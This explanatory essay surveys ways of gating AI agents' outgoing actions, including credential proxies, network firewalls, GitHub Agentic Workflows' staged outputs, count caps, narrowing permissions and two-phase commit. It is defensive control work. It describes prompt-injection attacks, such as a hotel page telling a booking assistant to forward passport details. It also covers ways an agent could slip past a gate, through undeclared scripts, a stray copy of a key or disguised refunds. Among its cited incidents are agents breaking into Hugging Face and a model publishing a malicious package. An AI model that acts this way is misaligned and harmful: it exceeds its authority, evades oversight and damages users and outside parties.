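# Limiting what AI agents can change by gating their outgoing actions

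## What an agent's effects are and where they leave the system

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop with tools, so that some of the model's text becomes actions such as searches, commands, payments and messages. Training can make the model less likely to choose a harmful action. Another approach leaves the model unchanged and places a gate, a trusted program, where actions leave the system. The gate allows, refuses, changes or holds each action. Computer security researchers worked out the principles of this approach in the early 1970s, when they were concerned about hostile programmers on shared mainframes. Database designers contributed the practice of preparing a change first and making it permanent later.

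### How text becomes an effect

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for recovering cleanly when an agent's task fails halfway. It describes an agent that reserves a flight, a hotel and a rental car for a holiday, then emails a confirmation.

To book the flight, the model writes a proposal, a short structured passage that names a tool (say, "reserve flight") and gives the date, route and passenger. The model can only produce text, so the program running the loop reads the proposal, finds the function with that name and calls it. This step is tool dispatch, and *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) identifies it as the point where model text turns into a system action. The function then sends the request over the network, along with a credential the airline requires, such as an access key. The airline's server checks the credential and writes a reservation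 into its database, and that new record is the effect. The program adds the server's reply to the model's input, and the loop repeats for the hotel.

An effect is a change outside the agent's own working state, such as a sent message, a payment, a changed record or a disclosed fact. A draft itinerary in the model's context is still working state. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) makes the same distinction, explaining that a program can always roll back the agent's context and accumulated information by truncating the text, but can only sometimes roll back what the agent has changed in the world.

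Disclosure makes it harder to separate actions that change the world from those that don't. Zhai and his co-authors list fetching a web page among the actions that leave the world unchanged, but a request also sends information out. *Kairos* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026), which describes a gate built around a virtual machine, mentions the case of a private key inside a web address. Fetching that address leaves the page unchanged but reveals the key to the page's owner. A gate that allows every action labelled "read" therefore misses this kind of disclosure.

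Tools that run commands can have effects that aren't listed in any proposal. Coding agents in particular can usually write and run scripts, and a single proposal to run a script may lead to dozens of file changes and network requests. Each network request still needs a route out and often a credential, but tool dispatch happens only once, for the whole script.

### Four places for a gate

A gate at tool dispatch has the most detailed description of what the agent is about to do. It receives the tool's name, the arguments and the destination before anything has changed, so an operator can write a rule in ordinary terms, such as "send email only to the traveller". *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing such rules, works at this layer. The agent proposes calls, and a monitor checks them against the policy that the application installed for the user's task. The gate can miss what a script does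 when the agent runs one because, as Hempel and colleagues point out, a monitor at this layer can check only the actions an agent declares.

The gate can also be placed where the credentials are held. A separate program can keep the airline key and attach it to approved requests, so the agent never has it. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) describes a "capability" as an unforgeable ticket that proves its bearer's authority. An access key works in much the same way, because whoever presents it gets in. A gate here can check which account a request would use and for what. It can't block effects that need no key, such as a post to an open web form, and the agent can bypass it by using a second copy of the key left in a readable file.

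A gate at the network exit receives everything that goes out, whether or not it was declared. Hempel and colleagues run the agent inside a small virtual machine and send all its traffic through a proxy that decrypts it, while a companion program on the host handles changes to the working directory. A tool call and a script the agent wrote reach the gate as the same kind of event. The added delay is small, about 1.9 milliseconds per file operation and 1.2 per request. The gate receives a destination and some values, but not the name of the tool or the role of each argument, a loss of meaning that the paper calls the semantic gap. A rule against booking two hotels would therefore have to work from the raw contents of web requests. *AgentBouncer* (2026) places its gate further inside the machine, at the system calls a program makes to open a file or a connection. It can therefore block one harmful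 action within a tool's run and let the rest of the run continue.

The last place an action can be checked is the receiving service. In Saltzer and Schroeder's airline example, a human reservation agent may make and cancel bookings for people whose names he can supply, but the airline might withhold the authority to print the passenger list, so that the right level of management reviews a police request for it. The service can interpret a request exactly because the request is about its own records, but it has no way to check that the traveller asked for Thursday or that the car is pointless without the flight. Whoever runs the AI agent also has no control over the airline's checks.

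Designers can gate an agent's actions at more than one point. The prototype by Chen and colleagues intercepts calls at dispatch and also blocks network access for commands by default. When a tool declares that it needs the network, the prototype starts a local proxy with a list of allowed hosts and routes for credentials.

Chen and colleagues also give a general reason why it matters where a gate is placed. Let H be the full history of what an agent has done, and π(H) the part of it that a given gate can observe. If H is acceptable, H′ is a violation, and π(H) = π(H′), the gate cannot reliably tell them apart. In the holiday example, the confirmation email can be identical word for word whether the flight reservation succeeded or failed, so a gate that inspects only outgoing email will pass both or stop both. The gate needs to observe more of the history, because better judgement about the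 same observations would not help.

### The reference monitor

The usual standard for a gate comes from a planning study for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, assumed that one of those people was malicious, had a legitimate account and could write and run programs. An agent with a command line is in a similar position, whatever its intentions. The study proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every reference a program makes to data, devices or other programs against a list of what its user may do. It set three requirements:

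- The system must always invoke the monitor. If some programs can skip it, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must meet the same requirements.
- The monitor must resist tampering, since an altered monitor protects nothing.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly in every case.

Anderson applied these requirements to GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the time. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran with that check suspended, which violated the first requirement. Even if the operating system itself counted as the monitor, its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many for anyone to verify.

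The size requirement is also a problem when the gate consults a language model, which is far too large to test completely. *AgentBouncer* consults one for every request that its prepared profile doesn't cover. Hempel and colleagues also use a model, but they keep it out of the part that has to be trusted. It decides only on effects that a written policy leaves open, and it can't overturn a refusal.

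Saltzer and Schroeder stated the first requirement as the principle of complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." For an agent, this means that no effect can occur except through the gate. They applied the principle to start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal running, and they were wary of saving time by remembering the result of an earlier check, since the authority may have changed in the meantime. *AgentBouncer* does reuse earlier results. Its model bases each decision on the task and the context of the tool call, and the system then applies that decision to repeated requests for the rest of the run. It can also extend a permission from one resource to everything below a parent resource, such as a folder. Reusing decisions is probably fine when a compiler opens the same library a thousand times, but it is riskier when the same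 request could be harmless at one point in a task and harmful at another.

Gates differ in what they rely on for complete mediation. Mohammadi and colleagues assume that every call with an effect passes through one of their adapters, the small pieces of code that connect each tool to the system, and their guarantees hold if it does. Hempel and colleagues use the virtual machine to confine the agent to channels they control. That is a stronger basis, but it still assumes that no other channels exist.

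### Which effects can be undone, and which can wait

A gate has more options with some effects than with others. Mohammadi and colleagues sort effects by two questions: can a later action undo the effect, and can the system delay it? From the answers they get these classes:

- Reversible effects, such as a database write, happen at once, and the system undoes them if the task fails.
- Effects that are reversible at a cost work the same way, but the undoing leaves something behind, such as a cancellation fee.
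- Bufferable effects, such as writes to local files, wait in a staging area until the system applies or discards them.
- Irreversible effects, such as emails, money transfers and physical actions, stay at the gate until the whole task is ready to commit, which is the step that makes its effects final.

The booking agent's four effects come out as follows.

| Effect | Can a later action undo it? | Can it wait? | Class |
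|---|---|---|---|
| Flight reservation | Yes, the hold is refundable | No, the agent needs the airline's reply | Reversible |
| Hotel reservation | Yes, for a cancellation fee | No, for the same reason | Reversible at a cost |
| Car reservation | Yes, possibly for a fee | No, for the same reason | Reversible at a cost |
| Confirmation email | No | Yes, until the reservations have succeeded | Irreversible |

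None of the four is bufferable. An itinerary saved on the traveller's own disk would be.

The email can't be undone, but the agent loses little by waiting to send it. Other irreversible effects can't be delayed, such as buying a non-refundable ticket when the next step needs the booking number. Hempel and colleagues call an effect "blocking" when the agent needs the real answer to continue. Their gate has to decide on a blocking effect before sending it, using whatever evidence is available by then. Even a reversible effect leaves some trace. The hotel receives the reservation before the cancellation, and the room may be unavailable to somebody else in between.

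The classes are also less objective than they look in the table. Zhai and colleagues class a sent email as "compensable", meaning that it has no exact inverse but a follow-up, such as a correction, can leave things acceptable. Mohammadi and colleagues call the same email irreversible. They disagree about what counts as acceptable. A correction can fix a wrong check-in time, but it can't take back a passport number sent to the wrong person. The stricter label is the safer default for a gate, since a needless wait usually does little harm. But somebody has to assign the label, and the safeguards in *Atomix* cover only the irreversible actions that its users have classified correctly.

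### Where bad effects come from

The plainest source is error: the agent books the hotel for the wrong night.

Prompt injection means planting instructions in content that an agent reads, such as a web page, a document or a message. It works because the model receives the user's request and this content together as one text and does not reliably distinguish instructions from data. A hotel's page might contain a line telling booking assistants to forward the guest's passport details. Hempel and colleagues measured how often such attacks succeed on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks with 629 injection cases. Without a defence, an agent built on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, carried out the attacker's goal in 47.0% of the cases, and one built on the newer Qwen3.6-35B did so in 28.3%.

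An agent may also exceed its permissions while doing its assigned task, even if nobody has planted an instruction and it has understood the goal correctly. If the company card fails, the agent might pay with a personal card it finds in the traveller's files. Hempel and colleagues cite the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as evidence that agents can compromise systems far outside their task.

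Hempel and colleagues separate confinement, which ensures that effects leave only through the gate and only once it releases them, from authorisation, the choice of which effects to release. Confinement holds for all three sources, but how well authorisation works depends on the source. Booking a hotel for the wrong night breaks no general rule about hotels, and *Agenra* acknowledges that its monitor can't enforce a rule missing from the policy. The authorisation checks in *Kairos* trace where the values in a request came from, and they assume that the agent isn't deliberately disguising those values. That assumption is fair for many injected agents but poor for an agent working against its overseers.

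### What the limit applies to

A limit on an agent's effects can restrict which actions leave the system, how many leave, or what follows from them. The first kind might allow email only to the traveller, and the second might allow at most four bookings a day. *Agenra* supports quotas and counts a call against the quota as soon as the monitor admits it, even if the tool then fails and the outcome is unknown. The third kind concerns what happens after an action has left. Once a confirmation email is sent, the traveller may give up a backup reservation and tell three colleagues to book the same flight, and no gate on the agent's side can prevent that.

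Hempel and colleagues guarantee that every effect passes the monitor, that none becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it, and that an effect the monitor refuses never becomes visible outside the system. A counter would also limit how many effects are released. Neither the guarantees nor a counter would limit what people and programs do with an effect after its release, and the dispute is over how far controlling which effects leave the system can substitute for controlling their consequences.

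One view is that a single gate covering every exit can limit an agent's effects, whatever happens inside the model. A second is that the system should check whole tasks rather than single actions, holding back a task's effects and releasing them together after the check. This resembles two-phase commit in databases, in which every participant promises that it can commit before any of them does. A third view, opposed to both, is that no gate can fully contain an agent's effects, because an agent must send something to be useful, and what it sends can convey more than its overseers meant to release. Computer scientists have known this difficulty since the 1970s as the confinement problem.

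## The case for routing every effect through one gate

If an agent holds no credentials and can act outside its environment only through a gate, it can directly cause only the effects that the gate permits. This holds whether the model misreads its task, follows planted instructions or works against its operators, because in each case it can only submit proposals to the gate.

The conditional needs four premises:

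- The agent has no credential that an outside service would accept.
- No connection, tool or shared file gives the agent another route out.
- The gate applies its rules as written, and the agent can't alter the gate or the rules.
- The gate performs exactly the request that it checked.

Removing credentials and closing routes each provide protection if the other fails. A stolen credential is useless without a route to the service that accepts it, and an open route does less damage when the agent has no credential. Removing credentials isn't enough alone, though, because some effects don't require one.

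The conditional doesn't guarantee that the permitted set P is a good one. An operator who permits refunds of any size can lose a lot of money even if the gate is sound. The conditional also covers only direct outcomes, not later consequences. But an operator can work out the worst direct outcome by reading the rules, without having to predict what the model will do.

### GitHub Agentic Workflows

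GitHub Actions runs automated jobs, such as tests after each change, for software projects hosted on GitHub. GitHub Agentic Workflows (2026) puts a coding agent inside such a job. A maintainer might have the agent read new bug reports and correct the documentation. The agent would offer its corrections as pull requests, which are proposed changes that a person can review before merging. Strangers write many of the bug reports, so the agent regularly reads text that could contain planted instructions.

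An ordinary job is a bad place to run such an agent. GitHub's *Under the hood* explains that all the programs in a job share one virtual machine, where any of them can read the access keys stored in settings and configuration files. GitHub's designers assume that the agent will try to read and write things it shouldn't, communicate over unintended channels and misuse the channels it has.

GitHub's *Security Architecture* describes running the agent in a container, an isolated environment with its own network. A firewall sends the container's web traffic through a proxy, which drops requests to any domain that isn't on an allowlist. The setup program gives up its own power to change the network rules before it launches the agent, so the agent can't inherit that power.

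The agent still needs a language model, and the model's provider requires an access token. A separate proxy keeps the token secret by holding it and forwarding the agent's requests to the provider. But any code running in the agent's container, including a rogue script, can also make model requests through this proxy, and GitHub warns operators not to rely on it to tell callers apart.

Agents similarly connect to tools through a gateway, using a common format called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The gateway starts each tool server in its own container, and only the gateway holds the tools' credentials. The workflow's author chooses which operations each server offers, so an agent might be able to read an issue (GitHub's name for a bug report or request) but have no tool for deleting a repository.

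While the agent runs, it can read from GitHub but can't write to it. GitHub says it aims to give the agent no access to secrets, but its *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), a working draft, allows the agent's process to hold tokens that permit reading, though none that permit writing. The agent could therefore leak a read token, but it couldn't use one to change a repository.

To open a pull request, the agent calls a tool that checks the request's format, adds it to a file and replies that the call succeeded, though nothing has changed on GitHub yet. Recording an intended effect without performing it is called staging. The agent can refer to a staged issue by a temporary identifier, which a later job replaces with the real number.

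Once the agent exits, separate jobs with write access take over. Each should have only the permissions it needs, so a job that creates issues can't also change code. The agent has tools only for the types of operation that the workflow enables, plus a few for reporting problems such as a missing tool. If the author doesn't choose any types, GitHub by default lets the agent request one new issue per run. The agent's requests then go through these checks:

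| Check | What it does | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Secret redaction | Masks known secret values in the agent's files | Fixed rule |
| Threat detection | Blocks every write if it finds injected instructions, leaked secrets or malicious code | Language model, by default |
| Format | Rejects a request whose fields don't fit its type | Fixed rule |
| Count | Rejects all requests of a type if there are more than its cap | Fixed rule |
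| Content cleaning | Removes unsafe text, and links to domains outside the author's list if there is one | Fixed rule |
| Target | Rejects a request aimed at a repository the author hasn't permitted | Fixed rule |

A job calls GitHub's servers to make the change only after that. The running agent's confinement is deterministic too, because the operating system, container software and proxies enforce it with fixed rules.

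Threat detection is the exception. By default, it uses the same AI engine as the agent with a different prompt, according to GitHub's *Threat Detection*. The detector receives the workflow's instructions, the staged requests and the proposed code changes, and returns true or false for each kind of threat. A single "true" or a detector crash stops all the writes. Workflow authors can add ordinary security scanners or use them in place of the model.

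The conditional still holds if the detector is wrong. Let R be the effects the fixed rules permit and M the effects the detector would pass. The system releases only effects in both sets, and R ∩ M ⊆ R whatever M contains. Even if the detector passes everything, the agent is limited to R. Planted text might well fool the detector, but it can't change the fixed rules, such as the cap on pull requests.

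GitHub lists the parts of the system that it assumes are sound: the processor, the operating system's kernel, the container software, the firewall, the gateway, the configuration and the compiler that turns an author's workflow into a job. It also leaves covert channels out of scope. These pass information through something not built to carry it, such as the timing of requests. A modern kernel is far larger than the operating system that Anderson judged too big to verify. GitHub's assumption that the gate is sound therefore rests on experience with widely used software that nobody has fully verified.

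### Limits by count and amount

Fixed rules can limit how much an agent does as well as which kinds of action it takes. If the documentation agent may open three pull requests per run and the workflow runs ten times a day, it can open at most 30 pull requests a day, whatever the bug reports contain.

The limit of three comes from a setting that caps requests of one type in one run. The default is one, and three is GitHub's example. If the agent asks for five, the job creates none. The author can also set it to −1, which removes the limit.

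The daily maximum of 30 also depends on no other operation opening pull requests, and GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)* describes one that can. An author may let the agent add changes to an existing pull request. If someone else has changed that branch in the meantime, the job by default opens a new pull request instead. The cap counts operations by the type the agent requested, so these new pull requests don't count toward the limit on opening them. Allowing three such additions per run could therefore raise the daily maximum to 6 × 10 = 60.

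A daily limit of ten is harder to guarantee. The limit in GitHub's *Rate Limiting Controls* applies to each user, and the workflow's author can set it between 1 and 10 runs in a window of up to 180 minutes. Allowing one run every 144 minutes would limit each user to ten a day, but two users could start twenty. By default, the limit also exempts everyone who can write to the repository.

A workflow that starts only on a schedule avoids the problem with users, but people can still re-run it. GitHub allows up to 50 re-runs of each run. If somebody re-ran all ten of a day's runs 50 times, and every run opened three new pull requests, the total would be 3 × 10 × 51 = 1,530. The agent can't start re-runs with a read-only token, so a person or another program would have to start them. An operator who wants to promise "30 a day" still has to count re-runs.

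Limiting the number of pull requests also doesn't limit their size. By default, one pull request may change up to 100 files, so 30 of them could change up to 3,000 files. GitHub opens them as drafts unless the author chooses otherwise, and the agent can't override that choice.

Effects that start other agents need tighter caps, because each new agent can start more. If every run could start three others, a single run would lead to 243 runs in the fifth generation. GitHub therefore allows each run to start only one other workflow by default, which keeps the growth linear. Issues and comments that the agent's jobs create don't trigger other workflows.

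The same arithmetic works for money. If a shop's agent may issue 20 refunds a day, each capped at 50 dollars, it can refund at most 20 × 50 = 1,000 dollars a day. The 50-dollar cap holds only if the gate reads the amount and currency correctly. The 20-refund limit requires one shared counter, since two copies of the gate that have each counted 19 refunds could both approve another. The 1,000-dollar limit holds only if every refund passes through this gate, including any that the agent could disguise as store credit or a price adjustment.

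The payment service also has to perform each approved refund only once. If its reply gets lost and the gate sends the request again, the customer may receive two payments while the gate counts one.

These numerical limits cap the damage, but the permitted actions can still be bad ones. According to GitHub's specification, an agent may still produce plausible but inappropriate content within its limits. Thirty unwanted drafts might take a maintainer an afternoon to review, and a shop can decide whether it could afford to lose $1,000. Limiting the number of actions works much less well against disclosure, because a single message can do all the harm.

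### Deriving the permitted set from a program

People who write GitHub workflows list the permitted operations by hand, apart from a few defaults. *ETAS* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a programming language whose compiler works out this list from the program. One reason to do this is that agents delegate work to other agents. The paper cites a coding tool in which the main session required human approval for sensitive actions, but a sub-agent it started ran in automatic mode and never asked for approval. A compiler that follows calls between parts of a program can catch this kind of mismatch before anything runs.

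The main example is a program that reviews code. An agent reads the source and proposes a patch, the program asks a person to approve it (g), and once the person approves, the program writes the patch to the repository (w). For each part of the program, the compiler derives ε, the set of operations that may reach the outside, and A, a description of the order in which the program may request operations.

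The compiler derives these sets from the program's structure, taking the union of two sets when one step follows another or the program chooses between two branches. The part that asks for approval and may then write gets ε = {g, w}. A programmer can rehearse this part by having a local handler intercept the write, so that nothing changes. The compiler then removes w from ε but keeps it in A, so a rule that forbids the agent from even requesting a write still applies.

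The central theorem concerns any complete program e for which the compiler derives

∅ ⊢ e : τ ! ε ▷ A, with ε ⊆ ε_b.

Here τ is the type of the program's result, and ε_b is the outer limit on its effects. Tan and colleagues prove that every finite run, with t as the record of what happened, satisfies

commits(t) ⊆ ε and reqs(t) ∈ Pref(L[A]).

The first part means that every operation the program performs on the outside world belongs to the derived set. In the second part, L[A] contains every complete sequence of requests that A describes, and Pref adds the beginnings of those sequences, so even a run that stops halfway has followed a permitted order.

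The proof goes through the possible steps of a run. Only one kind of step can add a performed operation to the record. That step happens only if no local handler has intercepted the operation, the operation is within the limit, and the host (the trusted program that carries out operations) has granted it. The rest of the proof shows that combining parts of a program never adds an operation that the compiler has left out of ε.

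The theorem assumes that the program's declarations and rules are well formed, that every outside operation goes through the host, and that these operations have only the effects they report. A tool declared as a "read" that also sends data to its maker would break the last assumption. Tan and colleagues also describe an incident in which a routing assumption failed. Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, was told that a security test was an offline simulation, but a configuration error had left the internet reachable. The model published a malicious package that affected outside users. No proof about a program would have helped, because the unexpected route was in the environment where the program ran.

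Even when its assumptions hold, the theorem limits only which kinds of operation happen, not how often they happen. Since commits(t) is a set, one refund and a thousand refunds give the same result. Rules about order have gaps too. The review program must satisfy "a request for approval comes before any write", but a program that asks once and then writes ten patches satisfies it, as does one that asks, is refused and writes anyway. The language leaves those cases to an ordinary "if" in the program and to the host, which checks the actual arguments and the history before it grants an operation. A cap of 20 refunds would also have to be enforced there.

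The safety guarantee comes mainly from the proof, and the tests so far are small. The compiler accepted two valid programs and rejected four altered ones. Ten scenarios with a coding agent also ended as expected, but scripts supplied the model's replies. These tests show that the checks work as designed when no attacker is trying to get around them.

### Permissions that only narrow

A gate with fixed permissions works poorly for actions that are harmless early in a task but dangerous later. For example, an agent can safely send a supplier a question before it has read the company's accounts, but after that, its message could leak them.

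In August 2026 Cloudflare, which sells network and security services, proposed a gate that keeps track of what a task has touched. Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model* describes the design, which gives every task its own credential that expires with the task. When a task starts, the system takes a preapproved task template, keeps only the permissions that both the person behind the task and the agent service have, and applies the data owners' policies. The resulting permissions are the task's ceiling. The agent can lose permissions during the task but can't regain them.

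Silverlock's example is an agent that compares a payment processor's report with two company ledgers every night. Its ceiling lets it fetch the report, read the ledgers, contact vendor support and post a summary to the finance team. When the report arrives, the gate withholds it from the model until the system has removed the agent's access to the processor and to vendor support, and every enforcement point has confirmed the change. If a confirmation fails to arrive, the report stays blocked.

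One of the ledgers contains a planted instruction to attach the full account history to a support case. The agent tries to follow it, but the gate blocks the attempt because the support channel closed when the report arrived. The network would separately block a direct connection. The summary can still go out, but only to the finance channel and in a fixed format of a status and numerical totals, with no free text.

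With the steps in this order, nobody has to decide whether the agent has fallen for the instruction. The order also eases the problem of identical observations that Chen and colleagues raised. A support request made before the report arrived may be worded exactly like a later one, but the gate records what the agent had read before each.

Silverlock also explains how the request the gate checks can differ from the one it sends. The existing DPoP standard ties a credential to a key and requires a proof with every request, but the proof covers only the method and the address. It would not cover a refund amount in the request body. The gate in Silverlock's design therefore freezes the whole request before checking it, then sends that same version.

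Cloudflare acknowledges that the proposal has drawbacks. A broad rule will block harmless work along with attacks, and the approved channel can still leak data if its format allows too much or an attacker controls the destination. The case of an agent serving several people with different permissions is still unsolved, because an answer based on one person's data may reach another. Someone also has to label data as protected before the agent reads it, and if the company has mislabelled the report, the support channel stays open.

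### What the agent loses

An agent with no secrets and few routes out can do less, which GitHub calls a fundamental trade-off between security and utility. Coding agents need compilers, scripts and the current state of the repository. Reinstalling everything inside a sealed container would repeat setup that GitHub Actions already does, and the firewall would have to allow more domains for the downloads. GitHub also notes that many coding agents rely on access to the whole machine and break in a simple container.

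GitHub's compromise is to show the agent the machine's own files, mostly read-only, and cover selected folders with empty ones. The agent can then use the installed tools without a second setup. Unlike the firewall, which blocks every domain that isn't explicitly permitted, this approach exposes nearly every file by default, so a key in a folder that nobody thought to hide would stay readable. The documentation also describes a version that exposes only some system folders but leaves the home folder writable. In both versions, the firewall has to keep the agent from sending out any secrets left readable.

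Withholding credentials limits an agent less than the objection suggests, because the gateway can use a tool's key on the agent's behalf. The documentation agent gets its pull request without having write access to the repository. The loss is greater when nobody can predict what a task will need. An agent investigating an unfamiliar fault may discover halfway through that it needs a log from a service outside its allowlist, and it then has to stop or wait for a person to change the configuration.

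Staging also deprives the agent of feedback. The agent receives a reply that its pull request succeeded before any job has tried to create it. If someone has changed the same lines in the meantime, the job opens the pull request from the older version. By then the agent has exited, and the conflict is left for a person to resolve.

That is tolerable for documentation fixes, and GitHub has other advantages. Pull requests can wait until the end of a run, and GitHub operates both the gate and the receiving service, so it can interpret each request exactly. A flight reservation can't wait, so the operator of a booking agent has to let it through during the run, before the gate can check how the rest of the task turns out.

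## The case for holding effects back until the whole task is checked

A gate that approves or blocks each action as it arrives can't take later steps into account, and a task can do harm even when each step looks fine. Chen and colleagues describe an agent that investigates an outage. It reads the application's logs, which happen to contain an access key, and runs commands to summarise the failures. It then writes a note on how to fix them and prepares a message for the on-call engineers' channel on Slack, a workplace chat service. An engineer would probably take the same steps in the same order. But if the key is still in the summary, the message reveals it to everyone in the channel.

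Supporters of staged commit want the gate to hold back a task's effects, check them together at the end, and then release or discard them. Chen and colleagues call the effects that need this treatment cross-step effects. The right decision about whether to release such an effect depends on evidence spread across the earlier events that influenced it, directly or through other events. Neither the effect alone nor any single earlier event provides enough evidence to decide.

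The outage example is a better argument for keeping records than for waiting, though. All the relevant events have already happened by the time the agent tries to send its message, so a gate that checked each action separately could still block the message if it had recorded where the summary came from. Silverlock's design for Cloudflare relies on such a record.

Waiting helps when the evidence needed to judge an effect comes later in the task, as it does for the booking agent's confirmation email. Permission can also change during a task. Chen and colleagues check effects against C_t = (I_t, A_t, P_t), where I_t is the user's intent, A_t is the agent's authority and P_t is the system's policy at time t. If the traveller calls off the trip while the agent is still comparing hotels, an email that was acceptable half an hour earlier would now be wrong.

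### Monitors that stop and monitors that wait

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) works out which rules a monitor can enforce if it can remember everything a program has done but can respond to a violation only by stopping the program. As Basin et al. (2012) summarize the result, the monitor can enforce a rule only if the sequence of actions is enough to determine whether a run complied, and no compliant run has a beginning that already breaks the rule.

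Computer scientists call rules of this kind safety properties. Let σ be the actions so far, τ any continuation, and P(σ) the statement that σ complies with the rule. For a safety property,

if P(σ) is false, then P(στ) is false for every τ.

A rule is a safety property if nothing the program does later can repair a violation. "Never email an outsider after reading the accounts" is a safety property because the program can't undo the email once it has been sent. A stopping monitor can enforce this rule by ending the run just before the program sends the email.

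The rule "reserve the flight, the hotel and the car, or none of them" isn't a safety property, because later actions can repair a violation. A run that ends after the agent reserves the flight breaks the rule, but the run complies if the agent goes on to reserve the hotel and the car. When the agent asks to reserve the flight, a stopping monitor can allow it and risk the run ending there, or it can stop the agent, so no trip would ever be booked.

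Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, studied monitors that can do more than stop a program. Theirs can also suppress an action while the program continues, and can insert actions of their own. With those two powers, a monitor can hold actions back and release them later:

1. The agent asks for f. The monitor suppresses it and keeps a copy.
2. The agent asks for h, and the monitor does the same. Nothing has left the system yet.
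3. The agent asks for c. The monitor inserts f and h, in that order, and then lets c through.

If the agent gives up after the second step, no reservation goes out, so the run complies with the rule. Ligatti and colleagues proved that monitors with these powers can enforce every rule a stopping monitor can, plus some that aren't safety properties.

The proof covers sequences of actions, but a real booking also involves replies. The monitor in the example releases f and h on the assumption that c will work, but the car company may have no cars left. By then the flight and hotel are already reserved, so the monitor has ensured only that the agent requests all three or none, not that it reserves all three or none. The agent may also need the airline's reply to f before it can choose a hotel.

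A monitor also can't hold back outside events that affect a task. If a cheap fare expires at noon and the monitor holds the agent's request for it past then, the agent misses the fare.

### Two-phase commit

Database designers faced the problem of late refusals when one change had to take effect on several computers or on none of them. A transfer between two banks, for example, shouldn't take money out of one account unless it also reaches the other. Jim Gray set out the classic solution in his *Notes on Data Base Operating Systems* (1978). One program acts as the coordinator, and each database is a participant. The participants first do the work provisionally and return their results, while locks stop anybody else from changing the same records. The protocol then settles whether the work becomes permanent:

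1. The coordinator sends every participant a prepare request.
2. Each participant checks that it can complete its part. If it can, it saves enough information to disk to finish or undo the change even after a crash, and then votes yes. If it can't, it votes no and may drop the change at once.
3. If every vote is yes, the coordinator writes "commit" to a log on its own disk. If any vote is no, or doesn't arrive in time, the coordinator decides to abort.
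4. The coordinator sends out its decision. The participants make the change permanent or undo it, release their locks and acknowledge. The coordinator repeats the message to any participant that hasn't acknowledged.

A participant that votes yes can no longer back out. The task commits when the coordinator writes a commit record to its log in the third step. If the coordinator crashes, it checks the log when it restarts. It continues telling participants to commit if it finds the record, and aborts if it doesn't.

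Suppose the airline, the hotel, the car company and the mail service all supported this protocol, with the program that runs the agent as coordinator. The agent would make its requests in the usual way. The airline would set a seat aside and return a provisional booking number, and the hotel and the car company would do the same. The agent would then write the confirmation email with those booking numbers, and the mail service would store it unsent.

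Now the coordinator asks all four to prepare. If the car company votes no, the coordinator tells the others to abort, so the airline and the hotel put the seat and the room back on sale and the mail service deletes the message. The hotel charges no cancellation fee because the reservation never became final. If all four vote yes, the coordinator logs its decision and the traveller gets three reservations and an accurate email.

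The protocol would also give a gate an ideal time to run its check, after the votes arrive and before the coordinator writes to its log. By then every provider has promised that it can complete its part, but none has made anything final.

The promise can leave participants stuck if the coordinator fails. Suppose it crashes just after receiving four yes votes. The airline can't put the seat back on sale, because the coordinator may have logged a commit and told the hotel before it crashed. But the airline can't confirm the seat either, because it doesn't know whether the car company voted yes. It can ask the other participants and follow the decision if one of them has received it. If they have all voted yes and heard nothing more, they all have to wait until the coordinator recovers, and the seat, the room and the car stay unavailable to other customers. Database designers call this blocking.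 A time limit doesn't solve it, because when the limit expires the airline still doesn't know which choice matches the others'.

### How Cordon stages a task

Cordon, the prototype that Chen and colleagues built, has phases called prepare, validate, and commit or abort. All the preparing happens on the operator's side, even though the names are familiar from database transactions.

During the prepare phase, changes to local files go into a shadow copy. When the agent runs a command, Cordon copies the working folder to a temporary location, adds the agent's earlier uncommitted changes and runs the command there. It then lists the files the command created, modified or deleted, and records them as staged changes. When the agent reads a file, it gets the shadow version. A coding agent can therefore write, test and fix a function without changing the real folder. Copying takes longer for larger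 folders, but discarding a shadow copy took a median of about 4 milliseconds in the prototype's tests.

Actions on the outside world go into an outbox, which stores requests that Cordon hasn't yet sent. Each entry holds the request's destination and content, a link to the earlier results that influenced the request, and the status of any approval it needs. The entry also holds an idempotency key, an identifier that lets a service recognise a repeated request and perform it only once.

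Validation then covers the whole task. If T is the task's transaction, E its outside effects, W its local writes and D its local deletions, the condition for committing is

commit(T) ⇒ valid(T, C_t) ∧ staged(E) ∧ recoverable(W, D).

Cordon may commit a task only if the task passes validation under the intent, authority and policy that apply at that moment, every outside effect is still in the outbox, and the system can still restore every file. If an agent has staged three messages and one leaves early, staged(E) is false and Cordon can't commit the task, even if the other two messages are harmless. The formula doesn't define valid(T, C_t), so the quality of the decision depends on the validation rules the operator supplies.

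If a rule requires a person's approval, the outbox holds the action until the person answers. The approval covers one action on one object, to one destination, and lasts for a limited time. Approving the Slack message wouldn't let the agent post a second one.

Before committing, Cordon writes a manifest to disk that lists the staged file changes, deletions and pending outside effects. It then copies the approved changes into the real folder and, in a separate operation, releases the approved entries from the outbox. A crash can interrupt any of these steps, so the recovery rule depends on how far the transaction had got.

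| State at the time of the crash | What Cordon does on restart |
|---|---|
| Prepared, with no saved record that a command ran | Aborts |
| Running commands, with partial records | Leaves the case for a person, since it can't prove how far the commands got |
| Validating | Validates again |
| Manifest written, commit unfinished | Finishes the file changes if the staged files and their targets are still consistent, and otherwise rolls back |
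| Committed, aborted or rolled back | Keeps the outcome and deals only with unfinished outbox entries |

After a crash, pending entries in the outbox stay pending and cancelled ones stay cancelled. An entry that Cordon had started to send when it crashed is harder to handle, because sending it again could pay a bill twice and not sending it could leave the bill unpaid. Cordon resends the entry only if there is evidence that the first attempt didn't complete. Otherwise it records the available information about the attempt and leaves it for audit or compensation, meaning a later action that offsets the effect. An unpaid bill is usually easier to fix than a double payment, though an operator whose agent sends urgent warnings might prefer the opposite rule.

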